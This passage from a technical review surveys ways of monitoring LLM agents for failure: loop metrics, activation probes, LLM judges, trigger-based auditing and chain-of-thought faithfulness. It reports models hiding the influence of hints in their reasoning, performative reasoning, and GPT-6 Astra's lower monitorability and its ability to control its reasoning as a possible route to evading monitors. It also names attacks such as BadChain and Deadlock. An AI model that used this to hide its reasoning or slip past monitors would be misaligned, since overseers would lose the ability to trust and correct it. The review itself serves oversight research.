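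These are the strict and looser settings described earlier, and their high precision means little because about 84% of the runs failed anyway. One fifth of the 2,000 runs served as test data, and the published percentages match a test set of 337 failed and 63 successful runs. This makes it possible to work out the false alarms:

| Alarm rule | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged | Precision |
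|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 38 (11%) | 0 (0%) | 100% |
| Cycle rate above 0.917 | 131 (39%) | 6 (10%) | 95.6% |
| Cycle rate above 0.842 | 220 (65%) | 23 (37%) | 90.5% |
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 287 (85%) | 45 (71%) | 86.4% |
| Full monitor | 322 (96%) | 53 (84%) | 85.9% |
| Alarm on every run | 337 (100%) | 63 (100%) | 84.3% |

The full monitor is only slightly better than an alarm on every run, and its F1 score is lower (0.904 against 0.914), as the paper acknowledges. Stricter thresholds do help distinguish failures from successes. At a threshold of 0.917, the monitor catches 39% of failures and flags 10% of successes, although the alarm comes on average 63% of the way through a run. At 0.957, precision is perfect, but there were only 38 alarms. With 63 successful runs and no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

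The monitor did better on airline customer service, where 76.0% of the runs it flagged failed (its precision), compared with about 60% of all runs. On retail tasks, it did slightly worse than choosing runs at random, with precision below the overall failure rate (a lift of 0.95).

### Whether the cycle rate adds anything to length

On SWE-agent, failed runs averaged 54.8 loops and successful runs 25.3. Failed runs were also 29 steps longer, so the 29.5 extra loops seem to reflect little more than the extra steps, as expected when an agent has only a few types of action and has already used most of them. Loop count and run length also predict failure about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.665 and 0.659.

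The paper gives no formula for the cycle rate, but it is most naturally read as the share of steps that return to an earlier state. The invented run would then have a cycle rate of 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The published averages fit this reading. One group of failed runs had a mean length of 99 steps and a cycle rate of 0.924, and another had a mean length of 29 steps and a rate of 0.755, which works out to about seven different states per run in both groups. For an agent that visits seven different states, a threshold of 0.750 acts like a limit of 28 steps, and 0.957 like a limit of about 163.

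The paper argues that its signal is not just length, because the structural features together had an AUROC of 0.790 and adding length did not improve it. This shows that completed runs contain information beyond their length. However, the paper also reports that several of these features closely track length, so adding length again was unlikely to help. The feature with the largest weight was whether the agent reached the point of submitting its work, which a monitor can't know until late in the run. Comparing the cycle-rate alarm with a step limit that has the same false-alarm rate would settle whether the alarm detects more than run length, at least for this agent.

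### Distance from past successful runs

A monitor can also measure how far a run departs from past successful runs, without looking for a particular fault or needing examples of failure. For each metric, it stores the mean and standard deviation over the successful runs, then calculates how many standard deviations the new run's value is from the mean. It combines the results into one score by taking their root mean square.

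Suppose past successful runs averaged 12 steps (standard deviation 4) and 3 test runs (standard deviation 1). The invented run has 8 steps and 2 test runs, each one standard deviation below the mean, so its distance is √((1 + 1) ÷ 2) = 1. This is an ordinary value, so an alarm is unlikely.

Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold so that the monitor flags 10% of known successful runs. They tested distance measures on several kinds of data. Distance in the text of the agent's messages had an AUROC of only 0.551. It had reached 0.805 on an earlier set of runs, but fell to 0.547 when they replaced the language model that played the customer, so the text signal depended heavily on that model. Distance in the agent's activations was more stable and reached 0.787, but measuring it requires access to the agent's model.

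Transcript length also affects this measure, because each run's score is the distance of its most unusual step and a longer run has more chances to include a very unusual one. When Naagarajan and Streif corrected for length, the AUROC for activations fell from 0.787 to 0.679. For failures in which no tool had returned an error, the AUROC was 0.624 without the correction.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues that a capable model often fails because random choices gradually carry it away from the usual route to a solution, and recovery becomes less likely the further it moves. This would explain why distance might predict failure, but the explanation fits tasks with one usual route better than it fits coding. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, 82% of SWE-agent runs followed a sequence of states that no other run shared, and 97% of failures showed a sudden change rather than a gradual decline.

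### The Cognitive Companion

Khan and Khan built a monitor to detect when an agent's reasoning has stopped making progress, even if the wording changes. It distinguishes an agent that is on track from one that is looping (revisiting earlier arguments), drifting (moving away from the task) or stuck (making no progress, often with shorter or more uncertain responses). When it detects a problem, it adds guidance to the agent's context without identifying the source.

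The Companion has two versions, both of which check every two steps. The first makes a second call to a language model, which reads the three most recent steps and returns a status, a reason and any guidance. This was the same model the agent used, the small open-weight Gemma 4 E4B. The second version is a probe on the model's activations in layer 28 of 42, averaged over the last ten tokens. It estimates only whether the reasoning is on track, and it intervenes when the probability of a problem exceeds 0.55.

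The first test used the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), which has no accepted solution and invites circular arguments. Khan and Khan measured repetition with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that two consecutive steps share divided by the number of distinct words in the two steps combined. For example, "the test passes now" and "the test still passes" share three of their five distinct words, which gives 0.6. With the first version of the Companion, average similarity fell from 0.367 to 0.176.

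The main experiment covered six tasks, none of which required tools, with three runs of six steps for each task and condition. The table shows the change in quality compared with runs without the Companion, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

| Task | Expected problem | Second model call | Probe |
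|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Looping | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus (a puzzle about identity) | Looping | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Consciousness | Drifting | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Start-up design | Drifting | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Database choice | Few problems | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | Few problems | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Mean | | +0.05 | +0.47 |

The second model call took 11% of the running time, while the probe added no measurable time because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Most of the probe's average benefit comes from the liar paradox, and without it the average falls to +0.16. The second model call reduced repetition in the first test but not on average over the six tasks (d = +0.01), whereas the probe still reduced it (d = −0.65).

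The results for individual tasks don't support Khan and Khan's conclusion that the Companion helps on tasks prone to looping or drifting and should stay off for structured ones. Both versions did worse than no Companion on the Ship of Theseus, and both helped with algorithm design. With three runs per condition, differences of this size could easily be chance, especially since Gemma graded its own work. Khan and Khan also observed similar or better quality in some runs where the Companion never intervened.

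The probe had very little training data. Its best AUROC, 0.840, came from 35 steps, 10 of which the first version of the Companion had labelled as problematic. The data collected for the six-task experiment contained only 3 problematic steps out of 32, too few to compute a cross-validated AUROC. The training tasks also overlapped with the test tasks. Khan and Khan describe the work as a feasibility study and don't report how often the alerts were correct.

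Khan and Khan also tried the second model call with two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, on three tasks each. The call intervened about once per run, but measured quality didn't improve on any task. They suggest that models of this size may be unable to act on guidance. The quality score may also explain the result, because it was based mainly on the response's length and completeness, and the average change was exactly zero for both models.

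## Using a second language model to score each step

A second language model, which researchers often call a judge, can assess whether a step makes sense, as in the first version of the Cognitive Companion. Counts of actions and repeated words cannot show this. The judge receives the task and some or all of the record so far, and returns a verdict on the latest step, a type of error, and a score such as its confidence in the verdict. The monitor can use the score as another signal. A judge can detect many more kinds of fault than a counter, but every check requires a model call.

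### How the Reasoning Safety Monitor works

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, present a monitor that checks a reasoning trace while the model is still writing it:

1. When the model writes a blank line, the monitor treats the text since the previous blank line as one reasoning step.
2. It sends the judge the original problem, all earlier steps and the new step. The judge needs the earlier steps to notice contradictions or a change of goal.
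3. The judge decides whether the new step contains one of nine types of error. Its instructions tell it not to re-examine earlier steps and not to flag guesses or questions, which are a normal part of reasoning.
4. It returns a verdict with five fields: whether there is an error, the type, a confidence from 0 to 1, an exact quote of the faulty text, and an explanation of at most 50 words.
5. If the judge reports an error and its confidence reaches the threshold, the monitor stops the model.

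The agent writes its next step while a second language model, the judge, checks the previous one. Any off-the-shelf language model can be the judge without extra training.

| Stage | Error type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the problem | Misinterpretation | The model mistakes what the problem asks |
| | Missing constraints | It leaves out a stated condition |
| | Symbol mapping error | It translates words into the wrong symbols or quantities |
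| Working it out | Logical fallacy | A conclusion doesn't follow |
| | Calculation error | The arithmetic or procedure is wrong |
| | Inconsistency | Two steps contradict each other |
| Managing the process | Reasoning loop | The model repeats itself without progress |
| | Goal deviation | It drifts away from the problem |
| | Premature conclusion | It gives an answer without the steps to support it |

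In the invented run, the agent leaves out the constraint "break nothing else". Suppose a judge flags "looks correct" at step 7 for this missing constraint, with a confidence of 0.7. A threshold of 0.6 would trigger an alarm with a lead time of one step, while a threshold of 0.8 would trigger no alarm.

### Errors in 4,111 reasoning chains

To find out whether all nine errors occur in practice, Wang, Zhou and colleagues had people label the faulty steps in 4,111 reasoning traces (4,155 in a revised version of the paper). Of these, 1,000 came from ordinary mathematics problems and the rest from four attacks on reasoning models.

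| Source | Traces | Most common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mathematics problems | 1,000 | Logical fallacy (34.6%), calculation error (25.2%) |
| BadChain, which plants corrupted worked examples | 2,294 | Goal deviation (60.8%), inconsistency (17.3%) |
| Preemptive answer attack, which plants a wrong answer | 377 | Calculation error (48.7%), premature conclusion (33.5%) |
| OverThink, which adds misleading paragraphs | 200 | Misinterpretation (74.5%), goal deviation (25.0%) |
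| Deadlock, which uses crafted inputs to cause loops | 240 | Reasoning loop (69.6%), goal deviation (15.8%) |

The three process errors made up at most 1.7% of errors on ordinary problems, so the paper treats them as strong signs of an attack. That inference doesn't hold for agents, because they often loop when nobody is attacking them.

### Accuracy, false alarms and delay

The main test used 450 traces containing an error and measured how often each method identified the first faulty step. One comparison method, SelfCheckGPT, samples several outputs and treats disagreement between them as a sign of a false statement. The other is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a mathematical solution.

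| Method | Found the right step | Named the right error type |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 44.36% | – |
| Process reward model (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 68.83% | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | 73.11% | 70.00% |
| gpt-oss-20b as judge | 82.66% | 75.33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 84.00% | 80.44% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as judge | 84.88% | 85.37% |

In the revised version, the best judge is Gemini 3 Flash, which found the right step in 87.11% of traces. The comparison favours the judges, because their instructions contain the same nine definitions that the human labellers used. Without those definitions, Gemini 3 Flash's score dropped to 63.11%, and its accuracy on reasoning loops fell from 94% to 2%. A judge told only to look for errors apparently doesn't count repetition as one, so an operator has to name every fault that the judge should report.

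Missing constraints were the hardest errors to locate. Even with the definitions, the best judge located only 42% of them, compared with 92% to 100% of logical fallacies and calculation errors. The monitor is therefore weakest at catching the kind of error that makes the invented run fail.

With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the monitor raised few false alarms, flagging 2 of 193 correct mathematical solutions (1.04%). The process reward model flagged 7, and a prompt that asked a model to check for factual errors flagged 163. Because the sample is small, the monitor's actual false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%. The rate may also be higher for agents, which explore more. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools, found that judges struggle to tell acceptable exploration from redundant attempts. *AgentTether* (2026), a system that corrects agents as they run, uses a moving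 average of recent scores so that one exploratory step can't trigger an intervention.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also ran the monitor during live attacks, with GPT-4o as judge. BadChain's success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 78% to 0%, and the preemptive answer attack's fell from 30% to 3%. However, a model stopped by the monitor gives no answer, which is safer than a wrong answer but doesn't solve the user's problem. Without the monitor, the Deadlock attack made one small model write 34 times its usual amount of text. With the monitor, the model wrote about a tenth of its usual amount, so the monitor probably stopped it well before it reached an answer.

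The monitor increased running time by 4% under the BadChain attack and reduced it from 428 seconds to less than 4 under the Deadlock attack. These measurements cover only attacks, many of which the monitor stopped early, so they don't show how much it delays a sound trace that runs to the end.

Splitting the text into steps at blank lines can also fail. In one case, a looping model wrote no blank lines, so the judge received the entire loop as a single step. The judge detected the loop but used up its output limit quoting it. The response took 50.06 seconds with the monitor and 41.92 seconds without it.

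### Training a judge on faulty runs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a judge for agent runs instead of relying on instructions. This requires many faulty runs with a known point of failure, which are hard to collect, so they made them from successful ones:

1. Choose a step, preferably in the middle of a successful run, and introduce a fault.
2. Have a strong language model write the rest of the run as it might continue after the fault.
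3. Record the altered step as the location of the error.

For example, if the agent in the invented run had run the full test suite at step 7 and fixed the problems it found, one could replace that step with "looks correct" and have a model write the remaining steps, giving a run with an error at step 7.

There were three kinds of fault: wrong reasoning or actions, useless loops and detours, and continuing when the task was impossible or already finished. The result was 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original, across mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. People who reviewed 500 examples agreed with the recorded location of the fault in 94.5% of them.

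Locating the error means naming the first faulty step. The agent can then return to the state just before that step and try again without repeating the whole task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that models could score about 71.5% when judged on the step number alone, often by guessing. They therefore counted a location as correct only if the model's description of the faulty content also resembled the real fault.

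| Model | Precision | Recall | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.78% | 28.46% | 3.28% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.64% | 64.66% | 9.07% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.07% | 68.97% | 5.54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.16% | 69.60% | 5.81% |
| TrajAD (Qwen3-4B after training) | 82.90% | 82.49% | 53.75% |

TrajAD's published F1 score (81.81%) is lower than both its precision and its recall, so those two figures appear to be averages over normal and faulty runs. If TrajAD is about equally accurate on both kinds of run, it flags roughly 18% of normal runs, a high false-alarm rate for a monitor that interrupts the agent.

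Training also helped on an unfamiliar kind of task. A version trained without the simulated physical tasks located 38.25% of the errors in them, compared with 11.48% for the untrained model and 52.54% for a version trained on all five kinds of task. Its F1 score for detecting faulty runs was almost the same as with full training (83.09% versus 83.84%), so the ability to detect faulty runs transferred better than the ability to locate errors.

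The synthetic data may make these results look better than they would be in practice. A different model wrote everything after the fault, and TrajAD might partly be detecting that change of model. The test runs were also complete, so TrajAD's input included the consequences of each fault, whereas a live monitor has to flag a fault before most of its consequences appear.

### Locating errors in real runs

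Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models fail to locate errors whatever their size, although they tested none above 8 billion parameters. Later evidence partly supports this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six frontier models as judges and found that detecting a failed run was easier than locating its cause. On software engineering runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro named the exact step in 17.9% of cases and Qwen 3.5-397B in 19.1%.

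Errors are especially hard to locate when runs are long or the error occurs early. *DeFA* (2026), a method that makes nearly nine model calls per run, located 52.7% of errors on one benchmark but only 17.2% in runs of 33 to 130 steps. *TrajAudit* (2026), which diagnoses failed coding runs, located 54% to 57% of the errors near the middle of a run and 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. *TrajAudit* explains that a flawed early plan often becomes visible only when the agent acts on it. TrajAD's test may therefore have been easier because it favoured faults in the middle of a run.

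A high location score can also come from the way people label failures. In data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always choosing the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. The same rule did little better than chance on failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step.

A retry may not need the exact location of the error. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for sampling again. Overall task success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run.

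### Behavior Cue Reasoning

An overseer has less to interpret if the monitored model marks the important points in its own reasoning. Cui and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, to do this with three special markers called behavior cues. The answer cue introduces the model's current best answer and should appear only when that answer changes. A continue cue or a stop cue then shows whether the model will keep reasoning. An overseer can read the cues, and can also swap the continue and stop cues to try to make the model stop or keep reasoning.

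Cui and colleagues created the training data by cutting off existing reasoning traces after each step, making the model answer immediately, and inserting every new answer into the trace at that point. Prompting alone didn't work because models tended to stick to the first answer they had written. Training did not reduce performance, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, rose from 62.5% to 69.2%.

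The cues helped a small monitor learn when further reasoning was pointless. The monitor saved up to 50% of the tokens that a perfect monitor could have saved when it was called only when the answer changed. On mathematics, the best version received only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them, without the reasoning. Training failed when the monitor had to decide after every reasoning step.

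The safety results are more mixed. In Hazardworld, a grid game with forbidden tiles, Cui and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether reasoning was leading to an unsafe move. Its F1 score never exceeded 66% with the cues or 49% without them, so neither version was reliable enough to use. They then replaced the model with rules derived from the outcomes of earlier moves, which had an F1 score of 99.54%. The rule-based monitor recorded safe moves the agent considered and substituted the latest one if the agent settled on an unsafe move. It recovered a safe move from over 80% of traces that ended in an unsafe one, and the success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

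This required an almost perfect classifier. The paper also doesn't test the same rules when they only block unsafe moves, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the cues. The agent's average reward, before any deduction for breaking the rules too often, fell from 4.64 to 3.99.

Behavior cues require fine-tuning the monitored model, and they suit short answers better than long ones like the code edits in the invented run. On AIME, inserting a stop cue always made both models stop, but inserting a continue cue made them continue only about a third of the time.

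### Calling the judge at every step or on demand

A judge that receives the full history rereads all the earlier steps at every call. In the invented eight-step run, it would read 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 steps in total, and in a 100-step run, 5,050. Dubey states that judging every step with a second model costs more than running the agent. His own monitor, which uses text embeddings, token uncertainty and information about actions, takes less than a millisecond per step.

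Giving the judge less to read can reduce the cost. *FinHarness* (2026), a monitor for financial agents, sends at most two earlier steps with each new one. A running risk score determines whether the step goes to a cheaper or a stronger judge, so each step needs at most one call. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) simulated a judge that reads one or two steps and moves to a window of eight only when the result is uncertain. Starting with two steps beat a fixed window in only two of six settings, at 12% to 23% extra cost on clean runs. Even this result is optimistic because the thresholds were chosen on the test data.

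A monitor can save more by calling the judge only when a simpler check flags a step. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes such a system, built to catch harmful actions rather than ordinary failures. Before the agent carries out each action, the system uses simple rules to check for risky commands and risky sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. It sends only selected actions to the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

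Another copy of the model revised the rules and the judge's instructions over five rounds, based on the errors of the previous round. The system kept a revision only if it increased this score:

J = recall − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens used ÷ tokens used at the start)

On the training runs, the final version had a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.075, and it used 46% of the original number of tokens, which gives J = 0.83. The table shows results for 149 recorded runs of new tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

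| When the judge is called | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| When the original rules fire | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| When the revised rules fire | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised system used 69% fewer tokens than a judge at every action but missed seven more unsafe runs. Its lower false-alarm rate is less certain, because the difference is only four runs (4 of 68 safe runs flagged instead of 8) and the system flagged 8 of 33 on a separate validation set. Zhang, Yang and Xu also counted refusals as alarms when Anthropic's safety filters blocked the judge's request because the run contained harmful material. Without these refusals, recall could be as low as 55.6% for the revised system and 64.2% for a judge at every action.

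The judge can't catch a fault in an action that the rules don't send to it, which explains five of the ten unsafe runs that only the full audit caught. In two of those five, the agent clicked a browser button, but the record contained only the button's number, so the rules had nothing to match. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found a similar gap in a monitor that makes no model calls and takes about 7 microseconds per run. The monitor's first layer flagged 3.2% of runs with a corrupted but correctly formatted tool call, and 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without one.

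The choice of low-compute signal for calling the judge therefore matters as much as the choice of judge. In the invented run, a rule that calls the judge when stated confidence drops below 50 would call it only at step 4, during the repair. A rule that calls it when the agent declares the task done with a requirement unchecked would call it once, at step 8. The judge would then read 8 steps instead of 36, and the signal could direct it to the missing check.

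### Whether the judge's confidence means anything

The threshold in the Reasoning Safety Monitor applies to the judge's own stated confidence in its verdict, and judges can be as overconfident as agents. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right. Wang, Zhou and colleagues print two example verdicts that report an error, and both have a confidence of 1.0. If most verdicts have confidence this high, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 would change almost nothing. An early version of their paper leaves the choice of threshold to future work.

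Token probabilities may not solve the problem. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that these probabilities rise above 0.999 when a judge has to answer in a fixed data format, as it does in the Reasoning Safety Monitor. In three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones, with an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.49 for telling them apart. A stricter threshold on such a score would tend to discard correct alarms and keep false ones.

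VERDI instead derives confidence from the judge's written reasoning, for example from whether its individual checks agree with its final verdict. This needs no extra model calls, and it raised the AUROC to between 0.56 and 0.70 for the Qwen models and reached 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures measure how well the score identifies a judge's mistakes, not how well it predicts that a run will fail. *Learn then Bet* (2026) cites methods for turning a judge's scores into an alarm rule with statistical guarantees, which an operator can use to set the alarm threshold.

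## Whether the written reasoning reflects what the agent computes

Some monitors count double-checks in the reasoning text, measure hedging or send the text to a judge. These methods depend on the text reflecting the process behind the agent's action. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it does. Signals from tool calls don't depend on this, because they show directly whether the agent did something, such as run a test.

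Written reasoning can be unfaithful in three ways. The text can leave out something that influenced the answer, the model can write the reasoning after choosing the answer, or training and observation can shape the text without changing the behaviour. Suppose that at step 7 of the invented run, the agent writes that the edit looks correct because it has traced every use of the changed function. It may actually have stopped because it read "fully tested" in a comment in the file, or because it had already decided to finish as soon as the test passed. It may also write such sentences because training rewarded them. The monitor would receive the same text in each case.

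### Comparing the text with the activations

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for reasoning that continues after a model has settled on an answer, which they call performative. They gave multiple-choice questions to two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Some came from MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mainly require recall, and others from GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions usually take several steps to solve. At successive points in each reasoning trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

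1. A probe read the model's activations up to that point.
2. They cut the reasoning off and forced the model to choose an option immediately.
3. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or returned "N/A" if there was no clear sign.

If the first two methods succeed while the text reader still returns "N/A", the model's answer is already available internally but not yet visible in the text.

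The probe had to combine activations from many tokens. A simpler probe that read one token at a time predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU-Redux with 31.85% accuracy, not much better than guessing among four options. A probe that learned which tokens to draw on reached 87.98%, averaged over all points in the trace. The same probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, which suggests that the successful probe decoded the answer from the activations rather than computing it.

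On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text reader reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. In the table, a value near 0 means that the answer became readable in the text about as fast as it became available internally.

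| Model and questions | Probe compared with text | Forced answer compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The text kept pace with the probe only for DeepSeek-R1 on the hard questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap between probe and text on hard questions was still about half as large as on easy ones. How hard a question is also depends on the model. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller gap on MMLU-Redux, probably because they had to work out answers that the full model could recall. A stronger agent may therefore reveal less in its text on the same task.

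Some of the gap may come from the text reader, which was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. An early answer can also change. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was correct for Python 2. DeepSeek-R1 then identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. But such corrections were too rare on easy questions to affect accuracy much. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

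### Consequences for counts of checks and stated confidence

Gemini also marked the points where the text changed course by backtracking, reconsidering or announcing a sudden realisation. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 0.045 of these per step in most MMLU-Redux traces, and 0.020 in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.096 and 0.053. This roughly twofold difference is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that these points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in internal belief. Changes of course also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond.

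A monitor that counts phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" would record quite a few checks in traces where the model's answer was never in doubt. The count gives some information about the model's uncertainty, but a single phrase is poor evidence that the model is checking anything.

Hedging in the text can similarly overstate a model's doubt. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues didn't ask the models for a confidence score, so the study doesn't show how closely such a score would match the probe's confidence. The probe predicts the answer the model will give, even if that answer is wrong. In the invented run, it might have shown that the agent was committed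 to finishing at step 7, but not that another test was failing.

### Decisions about tool calls

Some of an agent's choices of action also form early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. Before the first reasoning token, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks tested. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

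A probe could achieve this by recognising the situation rather than a decision, since a request with no suitable tool is often easy to identify. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also changed the activations while the model ran, adding or subtracting the average difference between activations before a tool call and those before a direct response. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. A similar change derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

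The written reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool could set the volume, Qwen3-4B originally wrote that it couldn't play music. After the intervention, it wrote that the request must refer to the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. A judge that read only this text would not see that an intervention had caused the misunderstanding.

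Other results are more mixed. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity* also found tool decisions in the activations of several models, with a Matthews correlation of at least 0.4 across many layers and positions (0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction). *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model trained to reason about whether to intervene. The model's decision was hardly more predictable from its activations than from its text until near the end of the reasoning, when the AUROC rose to 0.976. With reasoning switched off, the decision was predictable from the start, with an AUROC of 0.997. Training can evidently affect whether a model decides before or during its reasoning.

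### How often models disclose an influence

Researchers test whether a model's reasoning leaves out a cause by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the text has left out an influence. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) ran this test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly without a hint.

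Dhoot and colleagues tested models with simple hints, which stated the suggested answer in a tag near the question, and complex hints, which required a calculation to find it. They measured undisclosed following as how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, minus how often it chose the same option with no hint. Every model followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and undisclosed following ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to about 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but nearly always disclosed them.

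Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily influenced by hints, but GPT-5.5 was the most likely to leave their influence out of its written reasoning. For monitoring, such omissions matter more than how easily a model is influenced, because they determine whether the text contains anything to detect.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, an informal study that used automated research software from Redwood Research, covers thirty models and six types of hint. Disclosure declined from GPT-5, which mentioned hints fairly often, to the GPT-5.6 models, which rarely mentioned the ones they followed. All thirty models were more likely to disclose a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. This is mildly encouraging for failure detection, because following a wrong hint leads to a wrong answer.

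These figures depend heavily on how researchers obtain and score the reasoning. Closed models provide only summaries, so a hint missing from the summary may have appeared in the full reasoning. In the informal study, measured disclosure in the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts was much lower with Claude 3 Opus as the grader than with Claude Opus 4.8. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports overall faithfulness of 69.7% with one scoring method and 82.6% with another. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

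It also matters whether the monitor reads the reasoning or just the final response. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where open-weight models gave the answer suggested by a misleading hint. The reasoning and final response diverged in 55.4% of cases overall, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report such evaluations systematically in its safety framework reports. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning as a good reflection of the model's later behaviour, but that description can't be compared directly with OpenAI's results for its own models.

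### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported on 3 September, in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this statement. Astra performed tasks, and a second model had to determine, for example, whether a hint had changed Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding problem. The second model saw Astra's reasoning alone, its actions alone, or both.

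When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which omits or weakens the evidence and is more often empty or nearly empty. In three test environments, the gap largely closed when the monitor read longer traces of similar length from Astra and Sol, but in two others it remained. For instance, on some health questions, information that the testers had added changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that information.

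A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, although OpenAI doesn't consider all of that difference a real improvement. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. Monitors that could see the reasoning still did much better overall than those that saw only actions.

Shorter traces also change simple text counts. If an operator moves an agent from Sol to Astra, the number of hedges and written self-corrections may fall even if the agent is no more certain and checks its work just as thoroughly. Lowering the reasoning effort setting could have the same effect.

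OpenAI also measured how well the models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. This serves as an early warning, since a model that can control its reasoning this way might be able to hide things from a monitor. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model may also change its written reasoning when it is being observed.

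OpenAI adds that its evidence of monitor evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

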